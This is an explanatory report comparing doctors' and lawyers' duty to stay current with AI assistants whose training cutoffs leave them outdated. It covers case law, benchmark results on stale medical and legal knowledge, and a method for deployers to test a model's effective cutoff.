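# The duty to stay current in medicine and law, applied to AI assistants with training cutoffs

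## What professionals must keep up with, and why a trained model falls behind

Doctors, lawyers and other professionals have a duty to stay current, which means working from the guidelines and law now in force, even where these differ from what they learned as students. Professional codes state the duty, licensing bodies enforce part of it through compulsory courses, and courts apply it when a client or patient sues. AI assistants that answer medical and legal questions fall behind because companies train the underlying models on text that ends at some date. People then use the models for months or years, while legislatures and medical bodies keep replacing the rules that the text described.

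Florida's deadline for negligence suits is a simple example. A person injured through someone else's carelessness generally had four years to sue until the legislature cut the period to two. The change took effect on 24 March 2023 and covers only claims that accrue after that date, according to the Florida Senate's summary *CS/CS/HB 837 — Civil Remedies* (2023); a claim ordinarily accrues when the injury happens. The state's list of deadlines, *Limitations other than for the recovery of real property* in the Florida Statutes (2025), now puts "an action founded on negligence" under the two-year heading. A companion section, *Applicability* in the Florida Statutes (2023), bars any action that begins late, and the claimant then recovers nothing, according to the Chambers legal guide *Litigation 2026*.

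Someone hurt in a car crash on 1 April 2023 who relied on the old four-year limit and sued in early 2026 would have lost the whole claim, however strong, while believing that a year remained. The old limit still applies to a crash on 10 March 2023, so the deadline for that lawsuit is in March 2027. In December 2026, a person hurt in the earlier crash can therefore still sue, although it is too late for the person hurt in the later one (leaving aside exceptions, such as the protection for servicemembers on active duty). A correct answer depends on the new limit, the day it took effect and the as-of date, meaning the date whose rules govern the question, which here is the day of the injury.

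### What the professions require

American lawyers' duty to stay current comes from rules of conduct that each state adopts, usually based on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA). Model Rule 1.1 requires competence, which Bennett, Gunnarsson and Kisicki (2023), in *Annotated Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, divide into knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation. Under Comment 8 to the rule, a lawyer "should keep abreast of changes in the law and its practice", continue to study, and complete any continuing legal education the state requires. Minnesota's version of the comment has the same wording (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Rule 1.1 Competence*).

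Under Comment 2 to the rule, a lawyer may take on a wholly unfamiliar field if "necessary study" fills the gap, and Comment 5 ties the amount of preparation to what is at stake. A lawyer therefore need not know the field at the start of a matter, but must be up to date by the time the client gets the advice.

The most visible requirement in medicine is hours of continuing education. The Federation of State Medical Boards' *Continuing Medical Education Board-by-Board Overview* (2026) reports that 63 of 67 US medical boards require at least 15 hours a year. Alabama requires 25 hours a year and Illinois requires 150 over three years, while Indiana does not set a number. Fifty-five boards also specify some of the content, often opioid prescribing. Hours are easy to audit, but they are an indirect measure of whether a doctor is current, because a doctor can complete them all and still miss a guideline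 change that affects the next patient.

British doctors have a more direct obligation. The General Medical Council (GMC), which registers them, requires them in *Good medical practice* to "keep up to date with guidelines and developments that affect your work". They must also follow the law relevant to their work and regularly take part in training or professional development. The current version of the guidance took effect on 30 January 2024, according to the GMC's *Get to know Good medical practice 2024*. Irish doctors have both compulsory education and a duty under judge-made law to keep "reasonably abreast" of modern literature and practice, as Murphy (2025) notes in *Customary and Evidence-Based Practice in Relation to Medical Malpractice*.

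### How courts set the limits

Nobody can read everything, so courts must decide how much reading the word "reasonably" requires. An early English case on this question was Crawford v Board of Governors of Charing Cross Hospital (1953), in which a procedure during an operation had left a patient paralysed. Six months before the operation, the medical journal *The Lancet* had published a report suggesting that the procedure was likely to have that effect. The Court of Appeal rejected the patient's claim, reasoning that doctors could not be expected to read every article in the medical press, so failure to read a single one might be excusable. But the judges said that disregarding a series of warnings could well be evidence of negligence.

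The clearest statement of what lawyers must keep up with is in the California Supreme Court's decision in *Smith v. Lewis* (1975). Smith hired Lewis in 1967 to handle her divorce from a general in the California National Guard. Lewis advised her that the general's retirement benefits were not community property, which California spouses share, and left them out of the case. The benefits were the couple's only significant asset, and an economist at the malpractice trial put their present value at $322,032. The jury awarded Smith $100,000.

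Lewis argued on appeal that the law had been uncertain in 1967. The court agreed that it could not judge his advice by later law, so it looked at what was readily available to him when he gave it. The standard reference works and several appellate decisions all supported the same conclusion about the state pension, which made up most of the money. Reasonable lawyers could differ on the smaller federal pension, but Lewis had not done the reasonable research needed to form a view. The justices upheld the award. They said a lawyer must already know the "plain and elementary principles" that well-informed lawyers commonly know, and must also discover the additional rules that "may readily be found by standard research techniques".

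This division separates what a professional must know from what a professional may look up. It also limits liability. Lawyers do not guarantee that their advice is right, and a lawyer who researches a debatable point and then guesses wrong is not liable. The California Court of Appeal restated that protection in *Davis v. Damrell* (1981), along with its condition that the research come first. Dissenting in *Aloy v. Mash*, Justice Reynoso pointed out that, under this condition, a lawyer who skips the research may face liability even if the advice turns out to be correct. Reynoso found this troubling, but it shows how far the California courts treat checking as an obligation separate from being right.

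A lawyer whose own knowledge and research both fall short may have to refer the client to a specialist. In Horne v. Peckham (1979), the subject of *Legal Malpractice-Expansion of the Standard of Care*, a California appeal court approved a jury instruction that a general practitioner commits malpractice by failing to make such a referral when a reasonably diligent practitioner would have.

American courts took longer to reach a similar position in medical cases, because many compared doctors only with others in the same or similar communities. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Siirila v. Barrios* (1976) shows the difficulty. In November 1967 Honorato Barrios, a general practitioner in the small town of Houghton, began giving oxygen to a baby who had weighed about two pounds at birth, and continued on and off for about six weeks. The child lost his sight to retrolental fibroplasia, a disease of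 the retina. Barrios knew the recommended limit on oxygen concentration but did not know that long exposure could increase the risk. A paediatrician testified that the condition had become rare after 1955, once the profession learned of the danger.

Barrios nevertheless won. There was evidence that the oxygen had kept the baby alive, and that the eye damage might have come from the difficult pregnancy. A majority of the Supreme Court declined to rule on the standard of care (the level of knowledge, skill and care against which a court judges a professional's conduct) because the family's lawyers had not preserved the issue for appeal. In a separate opinion that was not the court's holding, Justice Williams, joined by one colleague, wrote that a general practitioner's duty should take account of "the state of the art", whether to consult a specialist, and local conditions. Massachusetts had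 already gone further in Brune v. Belinkoff (1968). As *The Elusive Standard of Care* (2017) recounts, the state's highest court stopped comparing doctors with local practice and instead measured them against the average qualified practitioner, taking into account "the advances in the profession".

Even a national comparison leaves a gap, because a whole profession can fall behind together. Peters (2024) explains in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* that American law traditionally judged physicians by their customary practices, which let the profession set its own legal standard. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body whose "restatements" of the law many courts follow, approved its first restatement devoted to medical malpractice (*Torts: Medical Malpractice Is Approved*, 2024). The restatement instead defines reasonable medical care as the care, skill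 and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances.

Epocrates' *Malpractice* (2025), a summary of a journal article on the change, says that custom still counts under this formula, but a jury may override it where it falls short of modern standards. A doctor of below-median skill can still be competent under the standard. It binds courts only where a state adopts it, and each state decides how far to do so. In states that adopt it, a doctor whose practice has fallen behind the evidence has a weaker defence in saying that everyone nearby still does the same.

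### How far professionals themselves fall behind

Medical knowledge changes quickly relative to a career of thirty or forty years. In *Siirila*, Justice Williams cited a newspaper report on the exam that family doctors had begun taking every six years to keep their certification. About 60 percent of the questions concerned knowledge or techniques that had not been well known six to ten years before. Examiners testing whether doctors are current will favour recent material, so the figure overstates how much of everyday practice had changed. *The Elusive Standard of Care* reports that only half of the guidelines on a US government website were still valid after about six years. Murphy says most guidelines last three years but gives no source.

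Murphy, summarising the same journal article as epocrates, writes that doctors have been slow to adapt to changes in medical science and tend to rely on decades-old training. The epocrates summary lists examples: stents may do no better than medication for stable coronary artery disease, many older adults receive drugs that carry extra risks at their age, and opioids have proved far more dangerous than doctors typically believed two decades ago. These examples support the claim that practice lags behind evidence, but they do not measure how fast an individual doctor's knowledge declines, so they provide no rate to compare with how fast a model becomes outdated.

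The evidence on lawyers consists mostly of individual failures. Bennett and colleagues collect disciplinary decisions. In one, a South Carolina lawyer wrongly believed that the time limit for a malpractice claim would not start until the treating physician gave an opinion that malpractice had occurred. In another, a Maryland lawyer failed to do "even cursory research" on whether a claim was viable. We cannot tell from such cases how common these failures are, but they show that professionals fail at both parts of the duty. Lewis, for example, had already met the rule when he claimed retirement benefits as community property for other clients, but he still did not check it.

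The right comparison for an AI assistant is therefore an actual professional, who is sometimes out of date, not an ideal one. But assistants and professionals fall out of date in different ways.

### Training, cutoff, release and retrieval

Current assistants run on large language models, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, the developer (the company that trains and releases the model) runs a huge collection of text through the function and adjusts the parameters so that it predicts each next piece of text more accurately. The model can then reproduce statements that recur in the collection, including legal deadlines and drug doses. This report uses "model memory" to mean what a model can state from training alone, without looking anything up. Model memory has no separate entry for Florida deadlines that an editor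 could correct.

The training cutoff is the date the developer gives as the end of the training text. The developer then trains the model further, tests it and releases it, often months later. A deployer, meaning a business or institution that offers the model to users in its own service, may take more time to build a product around it. The model's parameters normally stay the same after release, so on any given day its knowledge is at least as old as the cutoff.

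Suppose a developer set a training cutoff at the end of December 2022, released the model in July 2023 and withdrew it at the end of 2024. Its training data would have been six months out of date at release and two years out of date at withdrawal. Florida's deadline had already changed by the release date, but the model could never have stated from its training data that the new deadline was law.

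A later cutoff does not guarantee a current answer. A model with a cutoff of June 2023 would have been trained on some text about the new deadline, but also on years of law-firm pages, court opinions and forum answers that gave the old one. It could easily still answer "four years". A model's effective cutoff, the date up to which its answers on a particular subject are current, may therefore fall well before its training cutoff, and only testing can establish it.

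Retrieval is the usual remedy. The assistant's software, or the model itself, turns the user's question into a search, fetches documents from the web or a curated collection, and adds their text to the model's input. The model then answers from both the documents and its memory. Given the current statute, a model that would have answered "four years" can answer "two". Retrieval does not change the model's memory, so the old answer can return if the next user asks the same question and no search takes place. Retrieval also fails if the search returns a document that the same authority has since replaced, or if the model relies on its memory despite having a current document.

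This arrangement resembles the two-part duty in *Smith v. Lewis*. The model's memory corresponds to the settled principles a lawyer knows without looking them up, and retrieval corresponds to standard research. The comparison is useful, but it fails in at least two ways.

Practising lawyers hear about changes in the law all the time. A colleague complains about a new deadline, a bar newsletter mentions it, or a court rejects somebody's late filing. The lawyer may forget the details but still remember that something changed, and that vague memory prompts them to research it. A model has no such memory of changes made after its training cutoff. It has learned the old rule and has no reason to doubt it, so the question seems settled when it is not. A system that searches only when the model appears uncertain will tend to miss these cases.

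Second, the reasoning in *Crawford* applies differently to a model. The court excused the doctor who missed one article because a human reader has limited hours, but it withheld that excuse from a doctor who ignored repeated warnings. A model's training data contains no warnings published after the cutoff, however many there are. But an assistant with a search tool can search far more recent literature for a single question than a doctor could read in a week, so the excuse of limited reading time is weak. For an assistant without a search tool, the better question is why anyone offered it for subjects in which the rules change.

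### Whether the duty can apply to software

An AI assistant holds no licence, belongs to no profession and has taken no oath, so it is debatable whether the duty to stay current can apply to it.

The case for applying the duty to AI assistants starts with reliance. A claimant who misses the Florida deadline because of a wrong figure loses the same money whether the figure came from a lawyer or a chatbot. Courts have long tied the level of the duty to what a practitioner invites people to expect. In an earlier decision quoted in *Siirila*, the Michigan Supreme Court held specialists to a higher standard than general practitioners, partly because the public relies on their skill, and wrote that a specialist "specializes so that he may keep abreast." On that reasoning, a product sold as a clinical or legal assistant should meet a stricter standard than a general chatbot, because the company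 selling it has encouraged people to depend on it.

History also suggests that liability can exist without a licence. *The Elusive Standard of Care* describes how American states repealed their medical licensing laws in the first half of the nineteenth century, allowing anyone to offer treatment. Malpractice suits continued, and the period coincided with what historians call the country's first malpractice crisis. Courts sometimes treated bad care as a breach of contract. But when the law moved from contract to negligence, courts needed accepted standards to judge care by, and the organised profession helped to supply them. AI assistants have no comparable body of settled practice yet.

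There are serious objections to applying these professional standards to an AI assistant. Under the Institute's formula, competence is measured "among similar medical providers". If an assistant is compared with other assistants, and all of them rely on old training data, the test excuses them all, which is the same weakness that customary practice has as a standard. If it is compared with human professionals, the test may demand judgement that its maker never claimed it could offer. The duty also arises differently. In *Smith v. Lewis* it came with the decision to represent a client, and a general chatbot makes no such commitment when it answers a passing question.

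Sanctions are another difficulty. A medical board can refuse to renew a licence, and a court can order a lawyer to pay, which works because the person has something to lose. Software has no income or reputation, so assigning the duty to it could leave nobody responsible in practice and could tempt human professionals to treat the checking as done. Their own duty already covers the tool. Since 2012, Comment 8 has included "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology", and LawNext's *40 States, D.C. and P.R. Have Adopted the Duty of Technology Competence* records how widely that language has spread. A lawyer who uses an assistant therefore needs to understand that it has a cutoff. The ABA has applied the competence rule to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512.

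The objections are persuasive against treating the assistant as having a duty to stay current. They are much weaker against the narrower proposal of using that duty to describe what the whole service should do and assigning each part to people who can carry it out.

| Part of the duty | Who can carry it out for an AI assistant |
|---|---|
| Know the settled rules | The developer, who chooses the training text, publishes the cutoff and can test what the model states from memory |
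| Look up the rest | The developer, who can train the model to search and to follow what it finds; the deployer, who connects the sources and decides when a search is compulsory |
| Heed repeated warnings | The deployer, who can watch for changes in the fields it serves and correct the service between model releases |
| Refer when out of depth | The deployer, who can direct users to a qualified person |
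| Make an informed judgement | The doctor or lawyer who uses the assistant, where there is one |

The last row is the hardest to fill. A lawyer who asks the assistant about a deadline can check the statute before advising a client. An injured person who asks directly has no professional to check the answer, and may not know that deadlines change or that the date of the accident matters. Only the developer and the deployer can then do the checking a professional would have done, and they have to do it before the user asks.

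## Measuring how out of date a model's knowledge is

Developers and deployers who have to check for outdated information before a user asks need to know how old the model's knowledge is. The developer's published training cutoff gives a first estimate. The model's knowledge of a particular subject is often older than that, so a deployer in medicine or law also has to test the model on rules that have changed.

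### Calculating the age from the published cutoff

Developers usually publish a model's training cutoff in its technical documentation. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2 and the three other models in the company's latest range. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026 for that model. A deployer using the later GPT-6.2 Astra should look up its cutoff separately, because its training text may be newer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, a model card (a short technical description of a model), gives March 2026. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a separate card for Gemini 4 Argon, last updated on 13 October 2026.

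Anthropic publishes a second date beside the training cutoff. This reliable knowledge cutoff is the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", in the words of Anthropic's *Choosing a model*. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the training date was July 2025 and the reliable date was January 2025, six months earlier. For Claude Fable 5.1 both dates are June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*. Where the dates differ, the earlier one is the safer start for the calculation:

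age at time of use = months from cutoff to release + months from release to the day of use

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Counting from the end of June, its knowledge was two months old on that day and five months old at the start of December. The company has promised not to retire the model before 1 September 2027, when its knowledge will be 14 months old. If users' questions arrive evenly over that year, the average age of its knowledge when answering is eight months. This average understates the problem for a rule that changed on 1 July 2026, because the model's knowledge would lack the change for the whole year.

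An age in months is easier to interpret with a rate of change. Only half of the guidelines counted in *The Elusive Standard of Care* were still valid after about six years. If guidelines lapse at a constant rate, the share that has lapsed after m months is 1 − 0.5^(m/72), or about 7% at eight months and 13% at 14 months. This is a rough guide, because some fields change much faster than others and a new guideline often repeats most of the old one.

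Some models stay available for much longer. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page from mid-2026, still listed Claude Opus 3, with training data to August 2023, alongside Claude Fable 5, with data to January 2026. The same formula gives Opus 3 a lapsed share of about 28% by June 2026. Deployers who still use an old model in a product may therefore have a bigger problem than the newest models' dates suggest.

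### Why the published date is not enough

Google DeepMind gives March 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, as it does for the Gemini 3 family. The warning does not name the domains. On 1 September 2026, the model's knowledge of a given subject could thus have been five or nineteen months old, and a hospital could not tell from the model card which figure applied to cardiology. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, published in July, lists the same March 2026 cutoff among the model's limitations without this warning. A single date with no warning is therefore weak evidence that a model is equally current in every field.

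The concept of an effective cutoff comes from research that measured this unevenness source by source. The method requires documents that people revise over time, with a dated copy of each version, such as an encyclopedia article as it stood each month. The tester runs every copy through the model and records the probability that the model assigned to each successive piece of text. The probabilities combine into a measure called perplexity:

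perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of pieces and pᵢ is the probability of piece i. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better, which suggests its training data contained that version or something close to it.

Suppose a fragment of a page about Florida's deadline has three pieces, and only the last ("four" or "two") differs between versions. If the model gives each shared piece a probability of 0.5, "four" a probability of 0.8, and "two" a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is about 1.7 for the old version and 3.4 for the new one. The model therefore fits the old law better, regardless of the cutoff its developer has published. Because one fragment is weak evidence, the tester repeats the comparison over many documents from the same source. The version date that fits best overall is the estimate of the effective cutoff for that source.

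Effective cutoffs measured this way often differed from the published ones. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) attributes the mismatch in this earlier work to two features of the training data. The first is that new collections of web pages contain old material. Many developers train on Common Crawl, a public archive that periodically releases new copies of the web. A new copy still contains pages that nobody has updated for years, so a 2026 collection can include a law firm's 2019 article on deadlines.

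The other cause is imperfect removal of duplicates. Developers try to delete repeated text before training, but their software can miss paraphrases and copies that differ by a few words. The model may then train on several old versions of a page and only one copy of the newest. Both causes can make the effective cutoff earlier than the reported training cutoff, even when the developer has reported it honestly.

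The main limitation for a deployer is that the tester must be able to read the model's probabilities. Pęzik and colleagues point out that, in practice, this restricts the method to open models. Anyone using a closed commercial model has to ask it questions instead.

### Testing with dated news, and asking the model itself

Pęzik and colleagues built a test of this kind from news reports. They sampled about 80,000 items published between 2021 and 2025, used a language model to draft some 8,400 questions, checked them all by hand, and kept 1,713, or about seven for each week of the period. They chose questions about events that people could not have predicted, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024.

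The model under test had to answer briefly or write "I don't know". Another model then scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matched the reference answer. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two human raters (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.81 and 0.83). Finally, an algorithm searched the scores, in date order, for abrupt drops. The algorithm could find several drops in one model, which matters because developers often train in stages with text from different periods.

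| Model | Developer's cutoff | Drops that the test detected | Questions declined after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |

Grok-4's declared cutoff date was accurate, but GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had useful knowledge of the news only up to ten months before its declared date. These models are all at least a year old now, so the figures show how far off a published date can be and do not describe current products.

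Claude Sonnet 4's results are harder to interpret. Its average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, and Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the developer's cutoff may hide a decline that began almost two years earlier. But the share of questions the model declined also rose, from 29% to 47%. If a declined question scores zero, the average on the questions it attempted was about 1.75 in both periods, so the overall average fell because the model declined more questions. It may have had patchier knowledge of the later period, or Anthropic may have trained it to be more cautious about recent events, and the scores cannot separate these explanations.

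Asking a model for its cutoff gives unreliable answers. Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year before the date that both xAI and the test indicated. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before the detected drop and nearly three years before OpenAI's date. A model has no record of its own training, so unless the developer trains it to state the right date or puts the date in its instructions, it has to produce one from text written mostly before it existed. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may also have trained GPT-OSS-120B to be conservative about what it claims to know.

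An early stated cutoff did not make GPT-OSS-120B more careful. The model attempted about two-thirds of the questions on events after September 2023 and averaged only 0.19 out of 2 across the period. A deployer therefore has to test both a model's stated cutoff and its behavior on questions about later events.

Outdated knowledge is also harder to notice in professional work than in news questions. A question about a shooting in December 2024 is obviously about a recent event. Pęzik and colleagues give a less obvious example. They asked Llama 3.1 70B whether manufacturing workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. The model relied on older, less protective American thresholds and gave no sign of uncertainty. It did not mention that the EU had made this level its limit in February 2024, four months after the model's likely cutoff according to the news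 test. The error involved jurisdiction as well as age, and the user could not have spotted either problem from the question.

### When the model does not have today's date

A language model has no clock, so it can use today's date only if the software around it puts the date into the input or lets the model look it up. Consumer chat products commonly do this. A deployer who connects to a model through a programming interface may have to add the date, and can easily forget to because most answers look the same without it.

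A model that isn't given the date has to infer it, most obviously from its training text, where the latest events are those just before the cutoff. It may then answer as if it were still one or two years ago, which can make the answer wrong even when the model has the right rule. For example, a person hurt in a Florida crash on 1 April 2023 might ask in December 2026 how much time is left to sue. The model might correctly apply the two-year limit but assume the year is 2024 and reply that several months remain, when the time ran out 20 months earlier.

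A model asked for the latest guideline on a disease can only offer the latest one it learned in training. If it has both today's date and its own cutoff, it can at least work out that, say, 14 months have passed and that a newer version may exist. Models often misstate their cutoffs, so the deployer should supply both dates, taking the cutoff from the developer's documentation.

Giving a model the dates does not update its knowledge. It also does not establish which date the answer should apply to, which may be in the past. A useful test is therefore to ask the model each question with no date, then with today's date, and then with an explicit past date. If the answer changes between the first two versions, the service depends on the date line in its instructions and should never run without it.

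### Tests on medical evidence that has changed

The clinical tests check whether a model gives the current answer where an older one exists. For *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) built MedRevQA, a set of 16,501 questions, from the abstracts of systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question and draw an overall conclusion. The reviews were published between 2000 and January 2024 by Cochrane, an international organisation that specialises in systematic reviews and updates many of them. A language model turned each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three labels: supported, refuted or not enough information.

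Most of the reviews had never been updated. The remaining 4,379 covered 1,535 research questions, each with at least two successive reviews. The verdict had changed for 512 of these questions, which form a second set, MedChangeQA. One is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. The 2011 review called for larger and better trials, while the 2019 review concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, though perhaps only a little. Two annotators, one a physician, corrected all 512 pairs of labels by hand.

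Eight models answered from memory. Their F1 scores on the full set ranged from 36.5 to 45.7 out of 100. F1 combines how often a model's chosen label is right with how many of the right labels it finds. Vladika and colleagues scored the answers to the 512 changed questions against both the old and the new labels. Six models scored higher on the old labels, including GPT-4o (34.1 versus 31.1) and Qwen 2.5 (30.8 versus 26.0). Llama 3.3 (34.1 versus 26.7) and OLMo 2 (33.2 versus 29.3) scored higher on the new ones.

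Vladika and colleagues conclude that all eight models consistently rely on outdated knowledge, but their results support only a weaker claim. The models gave the outdated label for between 32% and 41% of the changed questions, and choosing randomly among the three labels would give it 33% of the time. Their F1 scores on the new labels, from 26 to 35, are also close to what guessing would produce. The mix of labels further complicates the comparison, because "Not enough information" was the old verdict for 237 questions but the new verdict for only 160. A model that tends to answer cautiously will therefore match more of the old labels than the new ones, whatever it remembers.

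The full set provides better evidence. The average score was lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. All the models had cutoffs in 2023, so the cutoff cannot explain a decline that began years earlier. Newer reviews might ask harder questions, but Vladika and colleagues found a more direct explanation in the training text of OLMo 2, which is open to inspection. They searched it for the title of every review and found that older reviews generally appeared more often, having had more time to spread across the web. A model can therefore retain an old conclusion after a new review has changed it, just as it can retain Florida's old deadline.

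### Tests on revised clinical guidelines

Guidelines are closer than reviews to what a doctor has a duty to follow. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built TempoMed-Bench, a test based on real guideline revisions. They gathered more than 20,000 candidate articles from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, and linked successive guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic into 3,411 chains. Where they had the full text of both versions, one language model extracted a recommendation that had changed and another checked it. They turned each of the resulting 721 changes into a multiple-choice question.

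The options include the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible recommendations that match neither version, and "I don't know". This design separates an out-of-date answer from one that is simply wrong, which a single accuracy figure cannot do. Guan and colleagues also asked each question with the options in three different orders, because models sometimes favour an option for its position. They tested 14 models without search, and five of them show the range:

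| Model | Current | Outdated | Neither version | "I don't know" | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 9.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 53.7% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 24.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% | 0.2% |

When GPT-5 chose a wrong recommendation, it usually chose the outdated one, by about five to one, so its errors came mostly from outdated knowledge rather than general medical ignorance. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, chose the outdated option more often but also made other errors more often. MedGemma, which Google adapted for medicine, was no better at identifying the current recommendation than some small general-purpose models.

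GPT-4o scored much lower than GPT-5 on accuracy, but it gave outdated advice half as often because it declined to answer more than a third of the questions. GPT-4o's behaviour could be safer for a doctor who would look up the guideline when the model declined to answer. Deployers comparing models should therefore check how often each one gives outdated advice, as well as how accurate it is.

Guan and colleagues then grouped the questions by the year of the newer guideline. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. They suggest this is because newer guidelines have had less time to accumulate citations and commentary, the same cause that Vladika and colleagues found in OLMo 2's training text.

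Scores declined gradually here but dropped abruptly on the news test because the two tests use different kinds of fact. Pęzik and colleagues deliberately chose events that nobody could foresee. A guideline committee mostly works from published trials, so a model may have trained on the evidence for a recommendation before the committee issued it. The model can also guess that the option with the newer drug is the newer rule. Some of the correct answers on recent guidelines probably come from such inference, which is useful but doesn't ensure that the model has the actual recommendation, with its doses and exceptions.

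When the question named the year of the earlier guideline, the models' accuracy was only 25% to 54% of what they achieved on the newer one. Their answers also varied irregularly between neighbouring years. This matters for anyone reviewing past care, which has to be judged by the guidelines in force on the day of treatment. A model trained on the new rule may wrongly apply it to the old case, so a later cutoff can make answers about the past worse.

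There are three reasons to treat the percentages with caution. Language models did much of the work of finding the changes and writing the questions. "Current" means the newest version in the collection, but for some guidelines that version dates from as early as 2008, and a newer one may exist elsewhere. Each question also names the guideline and its year, which patients and busy doctors often leave out, so models could do worse in ordinary use. Guan and colleagues also gave some systems search tools, but this only partly solved the problem.

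Both clinical tests compare models with one another, not with clinicians, so it is unknown whether choosing the outdated rule 15% of the time is better or worse than an average doctor would do on the same questions without looking anything up. GPT-5 is also well behind the models that OpenAI and its competitors now sell. Its results show that a strong model could have this fault, but a deployer needs fresh results for the model it uses.

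### Testing the rules a service depends on

A deployer can combine these methods to test how current a model's knowledge of the deployer's field is. The test requires people who know the field and a list of changes with their dates, but no access to the model's internals.

1. List rules that have changed, with the old version, the new version and the exact date on which the new one took effect. Spread the changes over several years before the published cutoff, and include some after it.
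2. Write a question for each change with search switched off. Where the old rule still governs some cases, write one question for each side of the date.
3. Ask each question several times and in different words, with and without today's date in the input.
4. Sort the answers into current, outdated, otherwise wrong and declined.
5. Group the results by the date of the change, and find the latest period in which the model still meets the level of accuracy that the service requires.

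The end of that period is the effective cutoff for the subject. Florida's deadline for suing over a crash shows why paired questions are useful. The right answer is four years for a crash on 10 March 2023 and two years for one on 1 April 2023. A model that answers "four" to both has kept the old rule. If it answers "two" to both, it has the new rule without its starting date, and in 2026 it would wrongly tell the person in the March crash that the claim had expired. A test with only the April question would miss this error.

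Each period needs enough questions to give a reliable score. A score of 70% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points with 20 questions and about nine with 100. Few specialties have 100 important changes a year, so a deployer may have to use periods of several years and accept an approximate date for when the model's knowledge ends. Legal services can build the same test from amended statutes, as researchers have done with German law.

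Because accuracy on guidelines declines gradually, the effective cutoff depends on how much accuracy the deployer requires. A service that helps students revise might accept 80%. A service that gives drug doses or filing deadlines should require far more, and may find that the model falls short even on changes made many years before its training cutoff. In that case, the model's memory of the subject is not safe to use alone, however old the rule is, and the service will still need to look up the rule even if it buys a model with a later cutoff.

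## Deciding which questions need a check for recent changes

Whether a service should check a rule for recent changes depends on how likely the rule is to have changed since the model learned it, and on how much harm the old version would do. A tax allowance may change every year, but a user who relies on last year's figure usually loses little. A drug recommendation can stay the same for years and then change because of a newly discovered danger.

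### How quickly medical guidance goes out of date

*Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001) matches the six-year figure for American guidelines, estimating that half of US government guidelines were outdated after 5.8 years. The researchers surveyed members of the panels behind 17 of these guidelines and searched for newer evidence. They judged that seven needed a major update, six needed a minor one, and three were still valid. They reached no conclusion on the last.

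One recommendation in a guideline can go out of date while the rest are still current. Researchers in Spain therefore followed 113 individual recommendations from four national guidelines, on depression, prostate cancer, stroke and childhood obesity. They counted a recommendation as outdated from the publication date of the first study that could justify changing it.

*How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) applied a similar method to 100 systematic reviews. Signs that a review needed updating included new information about harm and a change of at least 50% in the size of a treatment's effect. Reviews on cardiovascular topics went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of the others.

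The fastest changes came during the pandemic. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* covers 1,182 recommendations from "living" guidelines, which their publishers update continually. Half of the recommendations on treatments and other interventions lasted less than a year.

| What the researchers followed | Half outdated after | Share outdated earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 17 US guidelines | 5.8 years | 10% after 3.6 years |
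| 100 systematic reviews | 5.5 years | 15% after one year, 23% after two |
| 113 Spanish recommendations | More than four years | 8% after one year, 14% after two, 22% after four |
| 1,182 COVID-19 recommendations | About two years | 25% after 11 months |

The first three studies measured when new evidence called for an update, so their figures probably overstate how often the official advice changes. The responsible body may take years to issue an update, and the old guideline stays in force until then. An update may also leave the advice unchanged. The verdict stayed the same for two-thirds of the questions behind MedChangeQA. The figures also depend on judgement, since the clinicians and methodologists in the Spanish study agreed poorly on which new studies mattered.

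### Why a half-life alone is misleading

The US guidelines and the systematic reviews had nearly the same half-life, but far more of the reviews went out of date early. If guidelines expired at a constant rate with a half-life of 5.8 years, 35% would be outdated after 3.6 years (1 − 0.5^(3.6/5.8)), but only 10% were. For reviews, the same formula gives 22% after two years, close to the observed 23%.

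The constant-rate estimate that 7% of guidelines become outdated in eight months is therefore too high for newly issued guidelines, and it may be too low for old ones. Of the US guidelines still valid at 3.6 years, about 44% were outdated by 5.8 years. So a deployer should record how old each guideline was at the model's cutoff.

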